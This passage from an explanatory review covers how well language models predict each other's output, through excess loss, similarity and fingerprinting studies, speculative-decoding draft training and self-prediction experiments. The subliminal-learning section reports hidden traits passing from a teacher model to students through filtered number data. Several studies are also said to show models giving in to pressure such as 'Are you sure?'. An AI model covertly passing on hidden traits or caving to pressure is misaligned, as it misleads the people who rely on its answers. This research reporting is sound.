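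The measured distances suggest that this happens in practice. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, 1.7 bits per byte would be an excess loss of 7.7 bits per token, yet GPT-2's entire loss on the personal narratives in Van Nuenen's experiment was 4.5 bits per token. It is also odd that rounding a model's weights to lower precision apparently moves it about four times as far as retraining it with a new seed. Kishino and colleagues found that rounding changes the scores of related models in nearly the same pattern across passages. The formula magnifies effects like this, which are tied to whole passages.

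The distance between seeds is easier to trust, since two models that differ only in their seeds should be about equally good at each kind of passage. At 4.5 bytes per token, Pythia-410M's average of 0.11 bits per byte is 0.5 bits per token. This is close to the 0.59 bits in the middle of Fehlauer and colleagues' ranking, which used a different method. So when one small model predicts a token sampled from another that differs only in its seed, the excess loss is probably around half a bit, about 15% of the estimated entropy of the text. For the other rows of the table, the order is more reliable than the values.

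### Human text and machine text

Both studies use passages that people wrote, so even a perfect estimate from these experiments would not be the excess loss on machine text. Fehlauer and colleagues compare models' predictions just after a human passage, so their results cover only the first token a generator would add. By the 500th token, the generator has written most of the context itself, and the two models may agree more or less than they did at the start.

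Separately trained models would agree more if the generator mostly produced common phrases, on which their predictions are close, and less if it produced many rare words, as GPT-2 did when Holtzman and colleagues sampled from its full distribution. The Pile is an even poorer guide for chatbots, because a fine-tuned model may stay close to its base on encyclopaedia articles but differ greatly from it when replying to a user. Kishino and colleagues did not examine how the distances between models change on other kinds of text.

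### Whether different chatbots give the same answers

Studies of chatbots' own answers avoid this problem, but they measure similarity, not prediction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used another model to convert every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

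The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", among other shared phrases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers' data may overlap, or that some models learned from text written by other models, but they did not test either explanation.

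The numbers are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas.

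An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore no higher than one would expect if their answers always contained different ideas. Some repetition is real, however, because when Jiang and colleagues compared answers from the same model, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate that Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs with different ideas. They also confirm that the models concentrate on one metaphor in their answers about time. Rivers appear in 90.2% of answers from the original models and 80.5% of answers from 15 newer ones.

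Nobody has a good human baseline for these requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be accurately repeating a human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and selected the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight of the 25 models. All 50 would come from one model if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a random 50 would include about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. The result is between these two figures, but closer to the one expected from distinct models.

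A shared preference helps prediction, but it covers only part of the text. If the generator chooses a river 90% of the time and the predictor gives that choice a probability of 80%, the excess loss on the choice of image is only 0.05 bits. The predictor must still predict the description of the river token by token, and the similarity of the finished answers is little evidence of how well it will do this.

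Jiang and colleagues computed the perplexity of some of the answers, given the request, under 56 language models to test whether models rate answers as people do. Grouping such scores by the model that wrote each answer would directly measure how well each model predicts the others' answers.

### Telling the models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that it is easy to identify which chatbot wrote a given answer, which should be hard if the answers were as alike as the word "hivemind" implies. They collected 11,000 answers to the same requests from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 of them per chatbot. On the rest, it identified the author 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It was right 97.2% of the time when choosing between only the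 two chatbots whose similar iPhone descriptions Jiang and colleagues quote.

The signatures are mostly in the choice of words. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced the accuracy, and it stayed at 91% or higher for a group of smaller models when their answers were limited in length or formatting was banned. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers, so the signatures must include what the chatbots say as well as how they phrase it. The first token alone identified the chatbot about half the time. Lin and colleagues found that base models often fail to predict a chatbot at the beginning of an answer.

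Sun and colleagues got different results for more closely related models, as the table shows.

| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four post-trained models from different developers | 96.3% | 25% |
| The base versions of the same four | 87.3% | 25% |
| Llama and Qwen, post-trained | 97.8% | 50% |
| Llama and Qwen, base | 81.7% | 50% |
| Four sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
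| Qwen2.5-7B, base and post-trained | 96.8% | 50% |

The base models were harder to tell apart than their post-trained versions, which suggests that pretraining on similar human text makes models fairly alike and that each developer's post-training then makes them differ more. The comparison is imperfect because the base models continued web pages while the post-trained ones answered requests. The four sizes of Qwen2.5, which probably share much of their data and post-training, were by far the hardest to tell apart.

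A change in sampling settings was much harder to detect than a change of model. The classifier distinguished Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers from its answers sampled in other ways with at most 59.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A single answer shows only one choice at each position, so it gives little evidence of how likely the alternatives were.

### Why similar models can have clear signatures

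The two results are compatible because they depend on different features of the answers. An embedding mainly reflects the topic and the idea, while a classifier can learn to rely only on habits of wording. Two chatbots might both compare time to a river, but one might start with "Certainly!" far more often. Sun and colleagues' comparison shows both similarity and difference. On a measure of shared words from 0 to 1, answers to the same request scored 0.499 when they came from different chatbots and 0.660 when they came from the same one.

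As Radvand and colleagues' result on long texts implies, high accuracy also requires very little difference in the probabilities. The minimum can be calculated, because processing a text cannot add information about who wrote it. If a classifier is right with probability a for both models, the divergence over a whole answer is at least

(2a − 1) · log2(a / (1 − a))

For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the classifier's accuracy a is 0.972, so the minimum excess loss is 4.8 bits. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy levels off once the classifier sees about 256 tokens. Over 256 tokens, that minimum is about 0.02 bits per token, which would be negligible.

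The true divergence may be far larger, since the formula gives only a minimum. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much larger, because it can't exceed 100% however different two models are. The 97% figure is therefore compatible with DeepSeek-V3 predicting GPT-4o either almost perfectly or badly, and so is a similarity of 0.81. Measuring how well each model predicts the other would require the probabilities that each gives to the other's answers.

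### Traces that affect related models most

Some of the traces that a model leaves in its text affect related models more strongly. In *subliminal learning*, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output does not mention. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original finding by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model that prefers some animal generates data, a filter removes any mention of the animal, and a student model trained on the remaining data acquires the preference. The data can consist only of number sequences. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and proposed that the transfer depends on shared starting weights.

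Later experiments have had conflicting results on whether the effect is limited to related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer between Qwen and OLMo models, and found no clear transfer in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, but before training it had never named them in 1,000 answers.

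Tang and colleagues used small base models to test more systematically which shared properties matter. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student. The table gives the share of students that did, and the median gain in those students' probability of naming the animal.

| Relation of student to teacher | Share of runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
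|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design and training data (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is far stronger when the student is a copy of the teacher's original model, though no single shared property is necessary. A student that differs from the teacher only in its seed acquires very little of the preference, even though it was trained on the same texts and agrees with the teacher on most common words.

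Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often but had no other connection to the teacher's sequences. In Pythia, these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. A predictor from any model family could in principle learn these frequencies from a long enough list, but how training on them changes the student's other behavior seems to depend on how closely the student is related to the teacher.

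Subliminal learning is an effect of extra training, so it does not show that unrelated models are worse at predicting the numbers. But it does show that a model's loss on a text may reflect little of what the text contains. If a teacher's preference doubled the frequency of one number from 0.1% to 0.2%, a predictor that did not account for this would have an excess loss of about 0.0006 bits per number. An ordinary comparison of perplexities would not detect that, but many such shifts together may be enough to change a student's favorite animal.

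## What extra training adds when a small model drafts for a large one

In speculative decoding, a small *draft model* (the predictor) proposes the next few tokens, and a large *target model* (the generator) keeps those that pass a token-by-token comparison of the two models' probabilities. Drafting saves more time when the draft model predicts the target better, so many researchers train draft models on the target's output. Their results show how much this training improves prediction.

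### How drafting works

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Checking existing tokens is much faster because the model can process them all in a single pass. According to *SD²* (Lasby, Sinnadurai and colleagues, 2025), generating a sequence takes about ten times as long as processing one of the same length.

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes one round of the procedure. Here q(x) is the draft model's probability of token x, and g(x) is the target model's.

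1. The draft model writes a few tokens one after another, sampling each from q.
2. The target model computes g at all of these positions in one pass.
3. From left to right, the program keeps each token with probability min(1, g(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and all later ones, and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, g(x) − q(x)). If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from g.

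Every round adds at least one token, and a poor draft model wastes time but does not change the quality of the text. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the output has exactly the same distribution as text the large model generates alone.

The earlier three-word example shows why. The draft model gives the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chatbot gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. When the draft model proposes the first word, the program always keeps it. It keeps the second word half the time and the third word a quarter of the time. After a rejection it always writes the first word, the only one to which the chatbot gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The second and third words end up with probabilities of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which leaves 0.8 for the first.

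After a wrong guess, the draft model continues from the corrected token, as Llama-2-7B did in the replays where it predicted its chat version's output. Drafting therefore tests prediction only a few tokens ahead.

### What the acceptance rate measures

The draft model proposes token x with probability q(x), and the program keeps it with probability min(1, g(x)/q(x)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate:

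a = Σ_x min(q(x), g(x))

This is the overlap of the two distributions. In the three-word example, it is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, even though both models rank the same word first and the program would keep every proposal if both decoded greedily. In the earlier near tie, where the two models assign 0.51 and 0.49 to the same two words in opposite order, greedy decoding would reject every proposal, but the overlap is 0.98.

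Unlike excess loss, the overlap is symmetric and insensitive to how badly the draft model underestimates a word. In the earlier example of the chatbot that opens a fifth of its replies with "Certainly", the excess loss kept growing as the predictor's probability for that word shrank, but the acceptance rate is 0.80 whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an acceptance rate of a implies an excess loss of at least about 2.9 × (1 − a)² bits per token. For a = 0.70 this minimum is 0.26 bits, just under the actual 0.29. Conversely, an excess loss of half a bit, roughly the gap between small Pythia models that differ only in their seeds, guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 58%.

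The acceptance rate also determines how much time drafting saves. If the program keeps each proposed token independently with probability a and the draft model proposes k tokens per round, a round produces an average of (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens. With five proposals, that is 2.9 tokens at a = 0.7 and 4.7 at a = 0.9. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an acceptance rate of 80% would raise the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66% and double that of Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token.

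Researchers report success in different ways. Some report the share of checked tokens that the program keeps, others the share it keeps of all proposed tokens, including those it discards unchecked after a miss, and others the average number of tokens per round. These figures can differ widely. If the program proposes nine tokens per round and has a 77% chance of keeping each one it checks, it keeps only about a third of all proposals. Changes within one study are therefore more informative than differences between studies.

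### Small models without extra training

In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) measured how often a small chat model matches a larger one when neither was trained for the purpose. TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat drafted for a compressed version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 prompts from each of four tasks. The average acceptance probability was 0.565 for open-ended chat, 0.538 for code, 0.532 for arithmetic word problems and 0.518 for algebra.

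These figures are not exactly overlaps, because the draft model proposed a small tree of alternatives at each step and the averages weight them all equally, including those to which the draft model gave lower probability. In the three-word example, weighting the words equally would give 0.58 instead of 0.70. The standard deviation within each task was about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50, so the probability of keeping a candidate was usually close to 0 or 1.

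Chat had the highest acceptance despite also having the highest entropy, at 1.8 bits per token against about 1.3 for code and word problems. A predictor can therefore come closer to the best possible prediction on text that is harder to predict in absolute terms. Abdellatif suggests that both models favor the same stock conversational phrases, while in mathematics the small model often fails to find the right number or symbol. This explanation is tentative because the study used one pair of models and answers of at most 64 tokens, and acceptance differed by less than 0.05 between tasks.

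Acceptance of candidates for the very next token also rose slightly over the course of an answer, from 0.520 in the first 32 tokens to 0.548 in the next 32. The draft model's weights did not change, so it may have been adapting to the text in its context, although later tokens may be easier for any model to predict.

### Gains from training on the target's output

Hong, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding*, provide the clearest before-and-after figures. They collected specialized target models' answers to questions, generated with greedy decoding, and trained small draft models on them. For a 70-billion-parameter biology model, they report that training on 4,000 examples raised a 1-billion-parameter draft model's acceptance rate from 33.0% to 41.4%, a relative gain of 25.4%.

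The table gives this result with others from the same paper. In the function-calling task, the target writes structured requests to other software. The first, third, fourth and last rows use Llama-3.2-1B as the draft model, and the second uses Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Target | Training examples | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model, 70B | 4,000 | 33.0% | 41.4% | 8.4 |
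| Reasoning model based on Qwen, 32B | 200,000 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Reasoning model based on Llama, 70B | 200,000 | 33.6% | 44.8% | 11.2 |
| Chinese-language model, about 8B | 19,000 | 29.5% | 36.7% | 7.2 |
| Function-calling model, about 8B | 2,000 | 60.3% | 82.6% | 22.3 |

Both reasoning models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For the Llama-based one, the gain was 17.7 points on code, 10.0 on mathematics and 6.0 on general questions. The gain on function calls was large after only 2,000 examples, probably because function calls have a rigid format that a small model can learn quickly.

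Training the small model on the target's text helps even when the questions differ from those in the test. Training on 20,000 function calls from another collection raised acceptance from 60.3% to 72.1%. In Chinese, training on questions and answers that the target wrote itself raised acceptance to 33.2%, about half the gain from training on real questions in the test domain.

In the Chinese and function-calling runs, the draft model learned from the target's full probabilities at each position, which usually worked better than learning from the text alone.

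The draft models kept the same number of parameters, so their small size cannot explain the wrong predictions that the extra training eliminated. Before that training, they predicted the output of these target models less well than models of their size can.

### Why the gains level off

Even after training, the draft models fail to predict many of the target's tokens. One explanation is that they are too small to learn everything the target does. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) take this view in *AdaSPEC* and argue that ordinary training wastes a small model's capacity on tokens it will get wrong anyway. They compare their method with DistillSpec, an earlier method that trains the draft model to match the target's probabilities on every token.

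AdaSPEC first trains a copy of the draft model in the ordinary way. It then identifies the tokens on which the copy improved most over the original, typically keeps the top 40%, and trains the real draft model on only those. Acceptance was higher than with DistillSpec in all 20 comparisons, which covered two pairs of models, five tasks and two lengths of training. The gain was between 0.4 and 5.1 points in 19 of them, and in the other, a programming task, acceptance was 65.1% compared with 49.9% for DistillSpec. The main results don't include an untrained draft model, so they show the advantage of one training method over another, not the full effect of training.

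The choice of training tokens affects how often the large model accepts the draft model's output. A 31-million-parameter draft model trained on school mathematics had an acceptance rate of 63.2% when it learned from the 40% of tokens with the most room for improvement, 49.0% when it learned from the 40% with the least, and 59.8% when it learned from all of them. These results support Hu and colleagues' argument, because a model with ample capacity should lose less from studying difficult tokens.

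Longer training also added little for a 350-million-parameter draft model on the same mathematics problems. Increasing training from 3 passes through the data to as many as 30 raised DistillSpec's acceptance rate only from 79.5% to 81.5%. The model may have been too small to improve much further, or it may have neared the limit of what it could learn from that dataset or by that method.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-OPD*, attribute a similar plateau to the training method. During ordinary training, the draft model always continues text the target wrote. In use, each proposal after the first also follows the draft model's own earlier proposals, which may be wrong. *On-policy distillation* trains the model on the situations its own choices create. Lei and colleagues let the two models write an answer together and record where each round of drafting began. They then rerun the drafting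 from those points and train the draft model on the target's probabilities for all its proposals, including the rejected ones.

When the target model reasoned at length before answering and decoded greedily, the extra training raised the average accepted length from 5.35 to 5.85 tokens per round. The draft model that averaged 5.35 had already been trained on the target's output, and the comparison used equal total computation, so the plateau under ordinary training was not the limit of the draft model's capacity. These draft models also receive the target's internal activity as input, which a predictor reading only the text would lack, so their accepted lengths are weak evidence of how well such a predictor would do.

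Long reasoning was harder to draft than direct answers. The draft models trained in the ordinary way averaged 5.35 tokens per round with reasoning switched on and 6.04 with it off. Lei and colleagues suggest this is because a reasoning model often has several plausible next steps. That fits the earlier finding that a small Qwen model repeatedly failed to predict how a reasoning model's sentences began.

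### When acceptance improves but the loss does not

A draft model can also get more of its tokens accepted without lowering its loss, the usual measure of prediction. Suppose the target always writes "yes" after some passages and "no" after others, and a small model cannot tell the passages apart. If the target writes "yes" 70% of the time, the small model minimizes its loss, at 0.88 bits, by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Its acceptance rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Giving "yes" a probability of 0.99 instead raises acceptance to 0.70 but more than doubles the loss, to 2.0 bits.

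In *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to draft for Qwen3-8B on 60,000 of the larger model's answers, changing only the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. For sampled text, they instead maximized the expected number of accepted tokens in a block, which they calculated from the overlap between those predictions at successive positions.

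At temperature 1, the average accepted length over five benchmarks was 5.00 tokens with KL training and 5.75 with the new objective. A different objective, designed for greedy decoding, made almost no difference when added to KL training, with 4.49 tokens without it and 4.50 with it. The main results for this pair again compare only trained models.

The gain at temperature 1 is about 15% with the same model and the same text. Part of it may come from the kind of trade-off in the "yes" and "no" example, so a longer accepted length after this training is not evidence that the excess loss fell. Acceptance gains after KL training are easier to interpret because that training reduces the excess loss directly.

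### Drafting across model families

Most draft models belong to the same family as their target and divide text into the same tokens. The acceptance rule depends on these shared tokens because it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same token.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing two models from different families with matching tokens, CodeGen-350M and Phi-2. Greedy decoding offers another solution, because the check then needs only the drafted text. A program can turn the draft model's tokens back into characters, split them into the target's tokens and compare these with the target's top choices. Some misses may then come from the splitting. If a draft ends at "mort" and the target's next token is "mortgage", the comparison fails even though the draft matches the start of the word.

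Lasby and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 as draft models for Llama-3.1-70B, with and without training on Llama's output. They used greedy decoding and Universal Assisted Generation, a technique for pairing models from different families. Before training, they removed half the weights in the draft models' main layers to reduce the compute needed to run them. The table shows the average number of tokens per round, including one from the target. The second column gives results for the same untrained models with a large Qwen target.

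| Draft model | Qwen2.5-72B target, untrained | Llama-3.1-70B target, untrained | Llama-3.1-70B target, half the weights removed, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.36 | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.81 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.03 | 3.43 | 3.63 |

Qwen models predicted the large Qwen better than the large Llama, but they were still useful for drafting across families. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was large in translation (3.86 tokens against 2.40) and small in summarization (3.45 against 3.25). A summary reuses many words from the source text, which is in both models' input. Some of the difference may come from the mismatched tokens or from one target being easier to predict than the other.

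Training improved the models' predictions of Llama's output even though they had lost half of those weights. Within the Qwen family, the same treatment left all three models slightly worse than their complete, untrained versions, probably because a Qwen model has more to learn from Llama's output than from a larger Qwen's. Lasby and colleagues did not report results for complete Qwen models trained on Llama's output, so training can probably add more across families than these figures show.

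Draft models from Llama's own family did even better. Without further training, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 3.92 tokens per round and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 4.54. Lasby and colleagues note that the developers had used distillation while pretraining these small models, which may explain their advantage. In effect, the models had already received some of the extra training that the other experiments test.

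### Separating size from unfamiliar text

A small draft model may fail to predict a token because the target model writes differently from anything in the draft model's training, or because choosing the token takes knowledge or computation that the small model lacks. The gains from extra training show that the first cause is real. Better training methods keep producing further gains, so the gains so far don't capture the first cause fully, and some of the remaining misses may be due to it rather than to the second.

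A difference in size cannot explain the tokens that Llama-2-7B failed to predict in its chat version's answers, because the two models have the same number of parameters.

To measure how much of a draft model's error comes from its size and how much from unfamiliar text, researchers could have it predict a large base model and its chatbot version, which differ only in post-training, on the same prompts. Misses on the base model's text would mostly reflect the difference in size, and any further misses on the chatbot's text would mostly reflect post-training. A second step is necessary because predicting the chatbot's text might require more or less capacity than predicting the base model's. Researchers would train one copy of the draft model on each target's output until acceptance stopped improving. If acceptance on the two targets became equal, the original difference would have come from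 unfamiliar text.

Hong and colleagues kept the same small draft model and replaced a general-purpose target with a specialized one. Acceptance of its drafted tokens fell from 60.7% to 37.5% in biology, from 49.6% to 35.7% in Chinese, from 59.4% to 55.2% in coding and from 78.3% to 75.4% in mathematics. Because the draft model stayed the same, its size alone does not explain the drops. But a biology model may use facts that a small model cannot store, so limited capacity could still explain some of the drop. The general-purpose targets were also not models of human writing, so the experiment measures the change from one machine's text to another's.

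A further control would train the draft model on human answers to the same questions, to test whether it benefits from the target's habits or just from practice with the subject. Hu and colleagues may have come close to this in one test, where they replaced distillation with direct fine-tuning, apparently on the answers in the dataset. Acceptance on school mathematics was 59.6% with fine-tuning and 59.8% with distillation, so learning the target's probabilities added almost nothing. But the target had itself been fine-tuned on this dataset, so its answers should resemble the ones in it. The result would probably not carry over to a chatbot with habits that appear in no human dataset.

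The untrained baselines are also limited because most of these draft models had probably already been trained on a good deal of machine text. TinyLlama-Chat and the small Llama and Qwen models are post-trained assistants, and the small Llama models had learned from larger models even before post-training. "Untrained" here means only that they had no extra training for the particular target. A draft model trained only on human writing would probably start with a lower acceptance rate and gain more from training on the target's text. Pythia-31M is probably the closest to such a model in these experiments, but Hu and colleagues' main results for it begin after it had learned from its target.

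## Predicting another model's answers and choices

A predictor can match another model's probabilities at almost every token and still predict its decision wrongly, as in the earlier example of a 500-token reply that always ends with "yes". It must predict the decision before the other model writes it, without the corrections that a draft model receives.

If sampling makes a model answer "yes" to some request 60% of the time, even a perfect forecaster will be right only 60% of the time. At temperature 0, a forecaster could in principle be right every time, but it might have to repeat the other model's computation.

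In some experiments, researchers first train the predictor on records of the other model's behavior. In others, they ask it for a forecast without this training. Only the untrained forecasts test whether a model can use what it has already learned to predict another model. Even these provide little evidence about models trained only on human writing, because all the language models that make forecasts in these experiments are post-trained assistants that have probably seen a good deal of machine-generated text.

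### Training one model to predict another

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot learn from its behavior. They trained one model to answer questions about its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. If the first model predicts its own behavior on new tasks better than the second model does, it must be using information that the examples do not contain.

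The questions are about a property of an answer the model has not yet given. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its continuation of a Wikipedia excerpt, whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers check the prediction by running the original prompt separately at temperature 0. The predictor has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers used 30,000 examples from six sets of tasks for training and six other sets for testing.

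Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Training raised this to 49.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same kind of data about GPT-4o, reached 36.6%. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. A difference in general ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples in a separate run.

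These figures probably understate how well one model can predict another on ordinary questions. A model with no information about another can still use its own answer as the prediction, which will be right whenever the two agree. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which different models give different answers, so this method would often have failed.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model predicts itself by *self-simulation*. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would internally compute the continuation, perhaps "Fuji", and then extract the "u" in later layers. An outside model has different weights, so it can simulate only its own continuation.

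Two results support this explanation. The training examples contained only each model's most likely behavior, but the trained models also learned roughly how likely the alternatives were. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, a well-calibrated forecast gives a 70% probability that the second character is "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training the outside model reduced the error only to 21.3.

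The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of forecasting. Where GPT-4o's answers changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If it had been relying on a memorized record of its earlier behavior, its forecasts would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

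Self-simulation should work only if the answer is short enough to compute internally. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Many of the decisions people would want to forecast come at the end of a long answer, where even a model's knowledge of itself seems to help little.

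### Where the self-advantage disappears

Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when they had to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy after training, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. Models may give in to pressure in patterns that another model can learn, such as giving in more often on difficult questions.

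A larger test of this kind gave the same result. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to find odd behavior in models' responses, edit the prompts and measure how often the behavior recurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The predictor receives the original conversation and a proposed edit, and forecasts whether the edit would substantially change the behavior.

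The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such examples about themselves and as many about each other. On new cases, the model trained on the other's behavior did as well as the model trained on its own. A model would have difficulty simulating itself here, because it would have to work out a whole response to the edited prompt and compare it with the original response.

That explanation may be incomplete, because Belinda Li and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same two models in a narrower test that involved only planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the general patterns of the target's behavior before any private knowledge becomes useful, which takes more data when the behavior is varied.

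Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models could judge their own temperature better than other models could, without training them for the task. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at various temperatures, then judged whether their temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the others, but neither group did better than chance. Models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one.

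This is weak evidence that self-knowledge gives no advantage, since no model could do the task. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores. A model can therefore infer its temperature only from the words in its output.

Song and colleagues also propose a stricter standard for introspection, that a model's report about its internal state should be more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with no more computation. This matters for forecasting because an outsider with access to Llama could run it on most of the prompts in *Looking Inward* with about as much computation as asking it for a forecast takes.

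*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticizes a different type of experiment, in which a model sees example sentences labeled according to its own internal activity and must label new ones. Earlier researchers had taken success as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only basic representations of the input words, and these matched or beat the language models. On one three-way task, Llama-3-70B had been right 46% of the time, and the classifiers 49% to 50%. An outcome that seems to depend on a model's private state may therefore be predictable from the prompt alone.

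They did not repeat the cross-prediction experiment, and they accept that it controls for what an equally informed outsider could learn. They object to the word "introspection", because a model that simulates its own answer is running its ordinary computation, which need not include any representation of its own internal states. This objection hardly matters for prediction, since the simulation helps the model predict its own answers whatever it is called.

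### What an untrained outsider can predict

The parameter-renaming study also includes forecasts from models that were not trained to make them, which are better evidence of transfer. Three large models read Gemma's conversations and judged whether each proposed edit would change Gemma's behavior. Their AUROCs were 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.82 for GPT-5.5, where chance is 0.5. A stronger model can therefore often forecast how another company's model will respond to a change in its prompt, at least when it has seen that model's response to the original prompt.

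Karvonen and colleagues also added hints to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The predictor had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint. The table shows accuracies calculated from the study's error rates, with equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would give 50%.

| Target and type of question | Target itself, untrained | Claude Opus 4.8, untrained | Target itself, trained |
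|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit posts | 50% | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 50% | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit posts | 50% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU | 59% | 80% | 72% |

Without training, the outsider beat the target's own forecast in every case. Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, which gives 50% accuracy even if its probabilities contain some useful information. The MMLU comparison also favors Opus, because unchanged answers are more often correct and Opus can probably identify the correct answer.

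Outside predictors can sometimes do better if they also see the target's explanation of an earlier answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Five untrained predictors saw a model's judgment of one case and forecast its judgment of a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the errors that could have been removed:

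gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%.

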